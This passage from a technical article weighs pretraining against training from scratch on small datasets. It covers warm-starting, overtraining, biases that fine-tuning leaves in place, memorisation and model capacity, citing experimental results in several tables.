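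| On the same dataset | 96% | 72% | 97% | 85% |
| On the other dataset | 97% | 57% | 91% | 68% |

Coser and colleagues emphasise the rise in training accuracy, which does suggest that any pretraining makes optimisation easier. On pictures, pretraining on the wrong dataset helped the model fit the training data as well as pretraining on the right one did, but it produced only 7 of the 22 points of improvement in held-out accuracy. On paths, it produced 1 of 18. Most of the improvement on new examples therefore depended on learning the structure of the right kind of data, as Amos and colleagues' emphasis on generalisation would suggest. Many of these results come from single runs with small transformers, but gaps of 15 and 17 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

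An architecture can also have the right structure built in, which leaves less for self-pretraining to add. S4 normally starts from specially calculated weights that help it connect distant parts of a sequence. Amos and colleagues found that self-pretraining raised S4's average accuracy on four tasks by less than 2 points with these weights, but by about 8 points with ordinary random ones. Built-in structure may also explain why He and colleagues, who used convolutional networks, needed no pretraining on 10,000 COCO pictures.

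For a language model trained on a few megabytes of French, self-pretraining offers nothing new. It helps classifiers because a label gives only one piece of information about a long input, while filling in hidden parts of the input gives an error at many positions. A language model already gets an error at every token, so a preliminary round of next-token prediction on the same text would just be more of the same training. The savings that Hernandez and colleagues measured for Python must therefore have come from the additional text rather than a change of training task, either because the text contained useful information or because training on it led to better starting weights.

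## The view that pretraining leaves a bias that fine-tuning does not remove

Pretrained weights can also be a worse starting point than random ones. They are biased towards the earlier data, and if that bias is wrong for the new task, as Charlet suspected of a bias towards English in a French model, fine-tuning has to undo it. A simple estimation problem shows when such a bias helps and when it hurts.

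### A guess that counts as ten measurements

Suppose someone wants to estimate a number from *n* noisy measurements. Each measurement is right on average and has a variance of 4, so it is typically off by about 2. Taking the plain average of the measurements is like training from scratch, and its expected squared error is 4/*n*. Pretraining is like starting with a guess from earlier data and counting it as 10 extra measurements:

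estimate = (10 × guess + *n* × average) / (*n* + 10)

If the guess is off by *d*, it shifts the estimate by 10*d*/(*n* + 10) every time, which is bias in the statistical sense. The average still contributes noise, but its share of the estimate is only *n*/(*n* + 10), so its variance falls from 4/*n* to 4*n*/(*n* + 10)². The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

error = (100*d*² + 4*n*) / (*n* + 10)²

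The guess helps when this is less than 4/*n*. Multiplying both sides by *n*(*n* + 10)² and simplifying gives the condition

*n* × (5*d*² − 4) < 20

When *d* is less than about 0.89, the left side is negative and the guess helps for any number of measurements. Otherwise it helps only up to *n* = 20/(5*d*² − 4), which is 20 when *d* is 1 and 1.25 when *d* is 2.

| Measurements | Error of plain average | Guess off by 0.5 | Guess off by 1 | Guess off by 2 |
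|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 3.34 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.87 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0351 | 0.0413 | 0.0661 |
| 1,000 | 0.00400 | 0.00395 | 0.00402 | 0.00431 |

Even past the crossover, a guess that is off by 1 raises the error by at most about 4%. A guess that is off by 2 raises the error from the second measurement on, and makes it 2.8 times as large with 12 or 13 measurements. Scarce data therefore justify using a guess only if it is reasonably close.

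The weight of 10 was arbitrary, though. The weight that minimises the error is 4/*d*², or 16, 4 and 1 measurements for the three guesses in the table. With that weight the error is 4/(*n* + 4/*d*²), which is always less than 4/*n*, so even the worst of these guesses helps a little. A guess does harm when it is given too much weight. Nobody knows *d* in advance, but a validation set can help to choose the weight. In a neural network, the learning rate, the number of updates and any regularisation have a similar effect, because they control how far the parameters move from their starting values.

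### A deficit that more data did not remove

In the Python experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, pretraining did harm that this model doesn't predict. With more than 100 million characters of Python, their 1-million-parameter models did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones. The effective data transferred was negative, as if pretraining had removed some of the Python data. Small pretrained models still did worse than models trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they needed to come within 1% of their best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the pretrained weights seemed to have hardened.

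In the estimation problem, the harm fades as data is added. The guess always counts as 10 measurements, so with 990 real ones it gets only 1% of the weight. For the harm to last, the starting point has to keep its influence however much data there is. This can happen in a neural network because its loss has many low points, where the estimation problem has only one, and gradient descent ends up in one it can reach from where it started.

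An experiment with image classifiers supports this explanation. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, and then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with others trained on all the data from the beginning. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each model classified correctly after training with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

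| Model | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, warm start | CIFAR-100, random start | CIFAR-100, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer convolutional network | 78.0 | 74.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| Three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

Warm-starting hardly affected logistic regression, which has no intermediate layers and a loss with a single valley. The neural networks did clearly worse after a warm start, although the convolutional networks fitted the training images equally well either way. Mismatched data can't be the reason, because both halves came from the same dataset. A few epochs on the first half were enough to hurt performance.

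Ash and Adams also measured the gradients during the second round of training. The network already fitted the old images, so the new ones produced much larger gradients and dominated the updates. Other researchers call similar problems loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn something new. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposed causes, including weights that have grown too large, units that no longer respond to any input, and changes in the curvature of the loss. Most of that work used small networks or reinforcement learning, so it may not explain what happened with Python.

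Ash and Adams tested whether better settings would remove the deficit by trying 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size in each round. Some warm-started networks matched those with a random start, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. They had apparently caught up by forgetting what they learned in the first round. Penalties on large weights improved the networks but did not close the gap.

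Ash and Adams found a simpler remedy that worked better. Before the second round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. In a basic network with *L* layers and no added constants, the shrinking multiplies the outputs by λ to the power *L*, so with three layers and a λ of 0.6, they fall to 22% of their former size. The highest output is still the highest, so the network gives the same answers with much less confidence. The old images then produce sizeable gradients again, and the new ones no longer dominate. In an experiment that added 1,000 images at a time, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from random weights each time, with much less training.

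These experiments used no augmentation and no learning-rate schedule, so the gap might be smaller with standard training. Hernandez and colleagues say that more tuning might have prevented ossification in their small models, and that large models might behave differently. Ossification appeared only with far more than a few megabytes of text.

### When the earlier data are of the wrong kind

Mismatched pretraining can also do harm on small datasets. Ash and Adams trained a network on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. Pretraining often helped when the fraction was small and hurt when it was large. For some dissimilar pairs of datasets, starting from random weights was better at every size. Ash and Adams found no easy way to predict when pretraining would start to hurt, but multiplying the pretrained weights by 0.3 and adding noise did at least as well as the better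 of pretraining and random initialisation.

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on much smaller tasks drawn from ten image datasets, with at most 500 training images per task and sometimes only one per class. Most of the models were first trained on many small tasks of the same form with other classes. This training started either from random weights or from the weights of a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures.

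The ImageNet weights usually helped on photos of birds, fungi, flowers and everyday objects. They did harm on handwritten characters and quick sketches, which look very different from ImageNet's photos, and also on photos of aircraft. The aircraft result is harder to explain and suggests that visual similarity doesn't reliably predict whether the weights will help. Since all the models went through a practice stage, the results don't translate directly to ordinary fine-tuning. Triantafillou and colleagues also chose the models' settings by accuracy on ImageNet classes, and settings that work well there may keep a pretrained network too close to its starting weights.

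Their results for one method show how much this can matter. The method, MAML, learns a set of starting weights and adapts them to each new task with a few updates. The first learning rate for these updates was 0.01, and a reader suggested a higher one. For models that had practised only on ImageNet, raising it to about 0.1 had these effects:

| Test images | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at about 0.1 | Gain |
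|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new classes | 36.1% | 45.5% | 9.4 |
| Flowers | 66.4% | 81.7% | 15.3 |
| Sketches | 27.2% | 44.0% | 16.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 38.7% | 55.6% | 16.9 |
| Traffic signs | 33.2% | 50.9% | 17.7 |
| Aircraft | 34.5% | 56.2% | 21.7 |

The gains were large on all three datasets where ImageNet weights did harm, as the estimation problem would suggest, because a worse guess should count for less. But they were about as large on traffic signs and flowers, so the original rate was probably too low for every task. Some of the bias that looks permanent may therefore remain only because fine-tuning didn't go far enough.

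### What fine-tuning leaves alone

Even thorough fine-tuning can't correct a preference if the target dataset contains nothing that bears on it. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved this for logistic regression. Take a model that classifies animals from two numbers, one for the shape of the ears and one for how dark the picture is, and suppose that every picture in the target dataset has a darkness of exactly 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies, so the weight for darkness never changes. After training, a pretrained model and a randomly initialised one have the same weight for ears, but each has kept its own weight for darkness. They agree on every picture with a darkness of 0 and may disagree at night. In general:

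final weights = part fixed by the target data + part of the initial weights that the target data never affect

A bias from pretraining, such as a language model's association between professors and men, survives in the second part. Pretraining can also be most useful there, if it has taught the model something true about pictures taken at night.

The first part doesn't depend on the initial weights, so pretraining can't correct a bias in the target dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in large image networks. For models trained from scratch, they plotted accuracy on ordinary test images against accuracy on altered ones, then measured how far pretrained models rose above the resulting line. Pretraining helped a lot when the altered images were upside down or had a tint that was absent from the target data. It gave almost no benefit when a tint was correlated with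 particular classes in the target data but not in the test data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' most practical example is a classifier for blond hair. In CelebA, a collection of photos of celebrities, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model that relies partly on gender can score well overall but do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on all of CelebA barely reduced this problem. They then made a carefully balanced dataset of 64 pictures, all of women, by pairing photos with edited copies in which only the hair colour differed. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these pictures was accurate overall and did much better on its weakest group. Models trained from scratch on pictures of this kind also avoided the bias, but were much less accurate, even with many more pictures. Pretraining had taught the model enough about faces to apply what it learned from pictures of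 women to men.

The proof applies only to a model whose loss has a single valley. In the warm-start experiments, the starting weights affected accuracy on ordinary test images as well. Deep networks also differ from the model in the proof because fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the target data.

### Losing robustness on small datasets

Every layer of a deep network helps process every picture, so an update that improves the answer for one kind of picture can worsen it for another. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured this damage with eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and unusual viewpoints. For each variant, they fine-tuned a network on that variant and tested it on the other seven. All the networks in the table below are transformers of the same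 size that had also trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

| Main pretraining data | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million pictures | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| Larger ImageNet, 14 million pictures | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's collection, 400 million pictures with captions | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion pictures with captions | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

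The networks with the most pretraining data started out best and ended up worst, but the training method also differed. The first two networks were trained on class labels and the other two with CLIP, which teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. To separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data, Hwang and colleagues compared smaller CLIP networks pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion pictures. These lost 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points respectively, so the amount of data mattered within CLIP. None of the networks pretrained only on labels collapsed in this way.

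Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset did more damage. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on fewer and fewer ImageNet pictures per class, its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and its variants. In another test, they fine-tuned networks on Stanford Cars, the collection of about 8,000 car photos that El-Nouby and colleagues used for self-pretraining. The LAION-2B network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.6% to 6.8%, while the accuracy of the network pretrained on 100 million pictures fell only from 52.5% to 43.9%.

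Much of this damage depends on the fine-tuning method. The results in the table come from standard gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. That would give it an average accuracy of about 57%, higher than any of the fine-tuned networks in the table. Hwang and colleagues still rank the two largest pretraining datasets last at this setting, but the difference is much smaller.

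Other remedies limit how much the weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the earlier task, and it cut the loss for the LAION-2B network to 12.5 points. Training only the final layer cut it to 2.0 points, but tends to give worse results on the target dataset. The right amount of change depends on how useful the starting weights are, and here they were very useful.

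A loss of accuracy on other kinds of picture may not matter to someone who only cares about the target dataset, but it matters if the model will later be used on pictures that differ from its small training set. Even then, the experiment isn't evidence for training from scratch on that set, because Hwang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned network only with its own pretrained version and with other pretrained networks.

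### Pretraining for too long

Language models can also become more fragile with more pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points during its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, it was about 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

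To find the cause, they pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. In a simplified linear network, they derived a reason for this. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength *s* lowers the loss by *s*², but it also gives the noise one more thing to disrupt, which adds *c* × *s*, where *c* grows with the amount of noise. The net change in the loss is therefore

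change = (*c* − *s*) × *s*

Strong patterns are worth learning despite the noise. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than *c*, learning each new one makes the disturbed network worse. Fine-tuning also disturbs weights that the earlier patterns depend on, although it is not random noise.

The learning rate again matters. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate for each. Very long pretraining eventually raised held-out perplexity on the target task for only two datasets, and perplexity on general web text for four. Lower learning rates delayed these increases but sometimes gave worse results on the target task. The amounts of pretraining were also extreme, since 128 billion tokens is more than 4,000 per parameter, and a common recommendation is about 20.

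*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle in a narrower valley of the loss. For a single weight *w* and a loss of *hw*²/2, where *h* is the curvature, an update with learning rate η changes *w* to (1 − η*h*)*w*. If η*h* is greater than 2, each update overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and *w* leaves the valley. At a learning rate of 0.1, *w* can stay only in valleys with curvature below 20, but at 0.01 it can stay in valleys with curvature up to 200. Fine-tuning at the higher rate then pushes *w* out of any valley with curvature above 20. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so this rule applies to them only loosely.

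The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Rofin and colleagues found that the sensitivity of its weights stayed flat until the rate began to fall, and that the amount the model forgot during fine-tuning then jumped. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. Lowering the rate is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all of their small models, and the models with more pretraining were nevertheless more fragile.

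Rofin and colleagues advise using the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that doesn't harm performance on the target task. In their tests on four models with a billion parameters each, lower rates preserved more of the models' general ability at the same training loss. However, they did not measure performance on held-out examples of the target task, which is what someone with a small dataset usually cares about.

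Developers can also change pretraining to make a model easier to fine-tune. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. For a billion-parameter model with 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best weight decay for these six tasks was 1.0 at every model size.

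None of these studies of overtraining tested a model trained from scratch on the target dataset, so they give no reason to avoid pretraining altogether. They do suggest that the pretrained model with the lowest loss isn't always the best one to fine-tune. Someone with a small dataset can fine-tune several downloaded models at a few learning rates and compare them on a validation set.

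## Does memorising a small dataset help or hurt on new data?

Charlet attributed the wins of training from scratch on small French datasets to memorisation, but in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, image networks that memorised wrong labels got worse at classifying new pictures. A memorised example influences a network's answers on new examples that resemble it, which can help if its label is correct and hurt if it is wrong. If nothing in the new data resembles the example, memorising it makes little difference.

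### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several image networks on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The table shows their results without weight decay or augmentation.

| Network | New pictures, true labels | Training pictures, random labels | New pictures, random labels |
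|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three intermediate layers of 512 units | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

With the true labels, all three networks also classified 100% of the training pictures correctly. A network with a perfect training score can therefore perform anywhere from chance level to well on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can fit arbitrary labels with only 2*n* + *d* parameters, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of inputs for each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth of what these networks had.

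Such networks fitted the random labels, so they can in practice represent more than simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a limit to simple functions therefore can't be why they generalise. Weight decay and augmentation can't be the main reason either, since together they raised Inception's accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

How memorisation affects performance on new data may depend partly on the order in which networks learn. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compares training on real data with training on noise, and concludes that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only later memorise individual ones. It also reports that regularisation can hinder networks from memorising noise while still letting them learn from real data.

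Memorising noise still makes predictions on new data worse. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks continued to fit every label, but their error on new images rose steadily until they did no better than chance.

### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

In these experiments, memorisation was at best harmless. However, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that on many real datasets a model must memorise to get close to the best possible accuracy.

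Suppose a collection of animal photos includes a single kiwi, and nothing in the other photos suggests that a kiwi is a bird. A network can label this photo correctly only by memorising its label. If it does, it will probably also recognise kiwis in new photos. A network that ignores every example that doesn't fit the general pattern will get them all wrong. Kiwis alone hardly affect the overall score, but many rare animals together can make up a sizeable share of new photos.

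Feldman measures the memorisation of a label by leaving the example out:

memorisation = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

If networks label the kiwi correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.85. The expected average of these scores over a training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A large gap therefore means that a network has memorised many labels, but it doesn't mean that memorising them made the network worse on new data.

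To estimate the cost of not memorising, Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the *i*-th commonest kind is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. On average, a kind that turns up exactly once among *n* examples makes up 0.47/*n* of new data. With ten equally common labels, a model that merely guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds the following to its error:

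0.17*n* × 0.9 × 0.47/*n* ≈ 0.07

The best possible error in this case is about 15%, so refusing to memorise raises it to about 22%.

Many memorised examples will be useless because their kind is so rare that it never appears again. A model can't tell from a single example whether its kind will reappear. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a model also can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare but correct one during training. Memorising a wrong label is most likely to do harm when the example belongs to a common kind, because the other examples already show the right label.

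Feldman's evidence includes models trained with differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the result. One such method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photos of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained normally. However, the noise these methods add could also have lowered accuracy. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes later experiments on images and text that support the theory, but warns that it may not extend to more typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them.

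The theory matters for small datasets because many kinds of example will appear only once in them. It doesn't favour training from scratch, though, because memorising the kiwi photo helps only if the network treats other photos of kiwis as similar, and pretraining on many pictures could plausibly teach it to do that. A pretrained network may also already classify kiwis as birds, in which case it doesn't need to memorise the photo.

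### How much a small transformer can store

If capacity explained Charlet's threshold, the model trained from scratch should have reached its capacity somewhere between 5 and 10 MB of French. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) provides a way to check this. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers from scratch on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 (11 bits), so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

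Morris and colleagues added more sequences until the total amount their models stored levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision increased storage by only about 9%.

A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters. If the input and output share one vocabulary table, Charlet's six-layer model (width 768, 10,000 tokens, 512 positions) had

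6 × 12 × 768² + (10,000 + 512) × 768 ≈ 50.5 million parameters

At 3.6 bits each, they could store about 182 million bits. The table compares this capacity with the sizes of the four datasets. The raw size counts all 8 bits of each byte, but a model that has learned common French words and grammar can predict much of the text, so it needs to store much less. The last two columns therefore use 1.2 bits per byte, the approximate rate of Charlet's later model, *Cadence-15M-fr*.

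| Dataset | Raw size (million bits) | Share of capacity | Compressed size (million bits) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 8 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| 5 MB | 40 | 22% | 6 | 3% |
| 10 MB | 80 | 44% | 12 | 7% |
| 20 MB | 160 | 88% | 24 | 13% |

The model has enough capacity to store all four datasets even uncompressed, and with compression it could store datasets of up to about 150 MB. Capacity alone therefore can't explain a threshold between 5 and 10 MB.

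Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter rather than 3.6, in small transformers with a different task and training procedure. At that rate, Charlet's model could store about 40 million bits, which is the raw size of the 5 MB dataset, but the 20 MB dataset would still fit once compressed. If the model had run out of capacity above 5 MB, it should also have reproduced its text less accurately on larger datasets, but the perplexities of 1.0 that Charlet attributed to memorisation continued up to 20 MB.

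GPT-2 also had enough capacity to store the dataset. With at least 124 million parameters, it could hold about 446 million bits, and the 20 MB dataset, once compressed, would take up around 5% of that. Pretraining may have already filled this capacity, but fine-tuning can overwrite what was stored.

### Having room to memorise doesn't settle the outcome

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text and found that small models memorised small datasets. The loss on new text began to fall only when the dataset became too large for the model to store. They suggest that a model without enough room for every passage has to use patterns that several passages share. If they are right, a model trained from scratch on 1 to 20 MB of French would memorise its training text and do badly on new text. But they trained their models for a very long time, with a million updates in the experiments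 on random sequences, and stopping early could produce a different result.

Song and Ye show that a model large enough to memorise its whole dataset can still generalise without delay. They trained small transformers on half of all the division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers return to zero on reaching a chosen prime. They also measured how long models of the same size took to memorise the same number of random answers. Smaller models learned the rule faster than they memorised random answers, and their accuracy on training and new problems rose together. Larger models could memorise faster, and typically fitted the training problems first and learned the rule later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

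Memorising first therefore delayed generalisation in these models but did not prevent it. Memorising may have been more harmful in another experiment. *Too Big to Think*, a workshop paper, reports that small transformers could extend arithmetic to new cases but failed to memorise facts, while larger ones did the reverse. When the training data combined both tasks, models of every size failed to extend the arithmetic.

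French has no single rule as compact as division, so we can't predict from either experiment how a language model trained on French will behave. A model can learn frequent words and constructions from a few megabytes of text, but that text will contain too few examples of many rarer patterns. Once the model has learned the common patterns, memorising particular passages may be the quickest way to lower its training loss.

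### Memorisation with and without pretraining

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021) tested how pretraining affects the balance between memorising and generalising. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and deliberately mislabelled up to half of the training examples. BERT's performance rose quickly, then stayed level for several epochs while it ignored the wrong labels. It memorised them only after that, and its performance on new text got worse. With 30% of the labels wrong, performance dropped by less than 1 percentage point if training stopped during the level period.

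The same architecture with random starting weights did worse overall and had no level period. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that pretraining helped image networks trained on data with wrong labels. However, when Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet, it began to memorise the wrong labels at once, so pretraining does not always delay memorisation for long.

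They also measured forgetting, which happens when a model classifies a training example correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. The table gives the share of learned examples that each model forgot at least once.

| Model | News text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 3.0% | 16.9% |
| BERT, random starting weights | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| LSTM | 78.2% | 98.8% |

Pretraining therefore helped BERT retain the training examples it had learned, even though it was slower to memorise wrong labels. Charlet's worry about catastrophic forgetting is about losing knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, which this experiment did not measure.

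BERT resisted odd examples, but it was also slow to learn rare classes. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences that contained one class of name, BERT needed at least 25 examples to begin recognising that class in new text, and almost 50 in biomedical text. Feldman's argument suggests this could happen because a model that ignores isolated wrong labels may also ignore isolated correct ones. But Tänzer and colleagues do not report the same test for BERT with random starting weights, so the weakness may not come from pretraining. They greatly reduced it by adding a layer that compares each new word with the average of the known examples in each class. With 15 sentences containing place names, this raised the score for that class by 40 points.

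Random strings test memory more directly because knowledge of language doesn't help to predict them. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on strings of up to 1,024 random letters. Both pretrained and untrained models memorised the strings, but the pretrained models did so faster.

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) found a small difference in the other direction. It compared GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model pretrained on 402 billion tokens, with the same architecture trained on only 143 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each model was trained on a set of new sentences for one to three passes, then tested on completing them from their first halves. The two models recalled ordinary sentences about equally well, but in some tests the one with less pretraining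 was slightly better at recalling random words and characters. Orhan suggests that long pretraining biases a model more strongly towards natural language, which makes unstructured text harder to remember.

These results are compatible. The weaker model in Orhan's test had already trained on 143 million tokens, several times as many as the 20 MB French dataset contains. Speicher and colleagues instead compared pretrained models with randomly initialised ones. Some prior training may make memorisation easier in general, while a lot may make unusual material slightly harder to memorise. Neither study suggests that starting from random weights helps with ordinary French text.

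Faster memorisation isn't evidence of useful knowledge. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) pretrained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then gave it a new set of random labels to memorise. After about five epochs of pretraining, each further epoch shortened the second task by roughly one epoch. Pretraining on pictures of random pixels also helped, and for a time each epoch of it shortened the second task by more than one epoch.

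Part of the reason was that the weights in the last layer had grown about 24 times larger, which led to larger updates. When Yu and Guth reduced these weights to their original size, the last layer no longer sped up training. The convolutional layers still sped it up after the same adjustment, partly through correlations among their weights. These results concern training speed, not accuracy on new pictures, which can't rise above chance when the labels are random. A pretrained network may therefore reach a low training loss sooner only because it started from convenient weights.

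A fine-tuned model memorises some examples more than others. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code had a memorisation rate of 3.71%. Removing the 10% of examples that a classifier ranked as most likely to be memorised, then fine-tuning again, cut the rate to 1.86%. Removing a random 10% cut it only to 3.65%. Removing high-risk examples is useful when the data are private, but Feldman's argument suggests some caution, because they could include rare examples that help with new data.

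### Mixing the target dataset into pretraining

Fine-tuning trains a model repeatedly on the target dataset alone, which encourages memorisation. Another method is to mix the target dataset into the general text during pretraining. In March 2026, researchers at a data-curation company reported that this method, which they call specialised pretraining, leads to less overfitting than fine-tuning alone, even when the target data is repeated dozens of times.

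They pretrained language models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The target datasets contained about 300 million tokens each and covered music (mostly in a text notation), chemistry and mathematical proofs. In different runs, the target dataset made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining tokens. At 5%, the number of repetitions is

0.05 × 200 billion / 300 million ≈ 33

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, including those pretrained only on general text, on the target dataset alone. They searched for the best learning rate and warm-up, and stopped training when the loss on test data no longer fell.

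| Target dataset | Reduction in test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The third column shows how much less pretraining a model needed to match the best result of ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. The last column compares the smaller model with one three times its size that had only general pretraining before fine-tuning. The smaller model did better on mathematical proofs. The reductions in loss look small, but the researchers also found gains of up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and 4 on music theory.

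During fine-tuning, the test loss began to rise after about five passes with either method. At the same training loss, though, the models whose pretraining had included the music data had a lower test loss. One of them had already made more than 33 passes through the data, yet it overfitted less than a model being trained on it for the first time. Overfitting therefore doesn't depend only on the number of repetitions. The researchers think general text acts as a regulariser because, when only a few per cent of each batch comes from the target dataset, the other examples discourage changes that serve only to memorise it.

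Mixing general text into fine-tuning, as Kotha and Liang did, should have a similar effect. When the researchers tried this with 10% and 20% general text, it slowed overfitting, but models that had not seen the music data in pretraining still did worse than those that had. The researchers don't know why the timing matters so much.

The benefit was larger when the general text had little in common with the target data. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the reduction in loss was about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the general text, and about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

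### A law for overfitting

Ordinary scaling laws describe a loss that keeps falling, so they can't describe overfitting. The researchers therefore split the test loss into the training loss and the gap between the two. For a fixed share of target data, and with *T* as the number of pretraining tokens,

training loss = A × T^−a + C

gap = B × T^g

test loss = A × T^−a + C + B × T^g

The training loss falls towards C while the gap keeps growing. Setting the slope of the test loss to zero gives the point where it is lowest:

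T = (aA / gB)^(1/(a + g))

Before this point, the model gains more from learning than it loses to overfitting. After it, the losses outweigh the gains. A higher share of target data makes the training loss fall faster but also makes the gap grow faster, so high shares suit short pretraining runs and low shares suit long ones.

The law, fitted to runs with shares of up to 5%, predicted that a share of 10% would start to overfit after about 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes over the music dataset. In the actual run, the loss began to rise at roughly 50 billion. The law also predicted that a share of 2% would overtake 5% at about 280 billion tokens, and in longer runs this happened at around 240 billion. These are useful rough forecasts, but the law has many adjustable coefficients and all three datasets were the same size.

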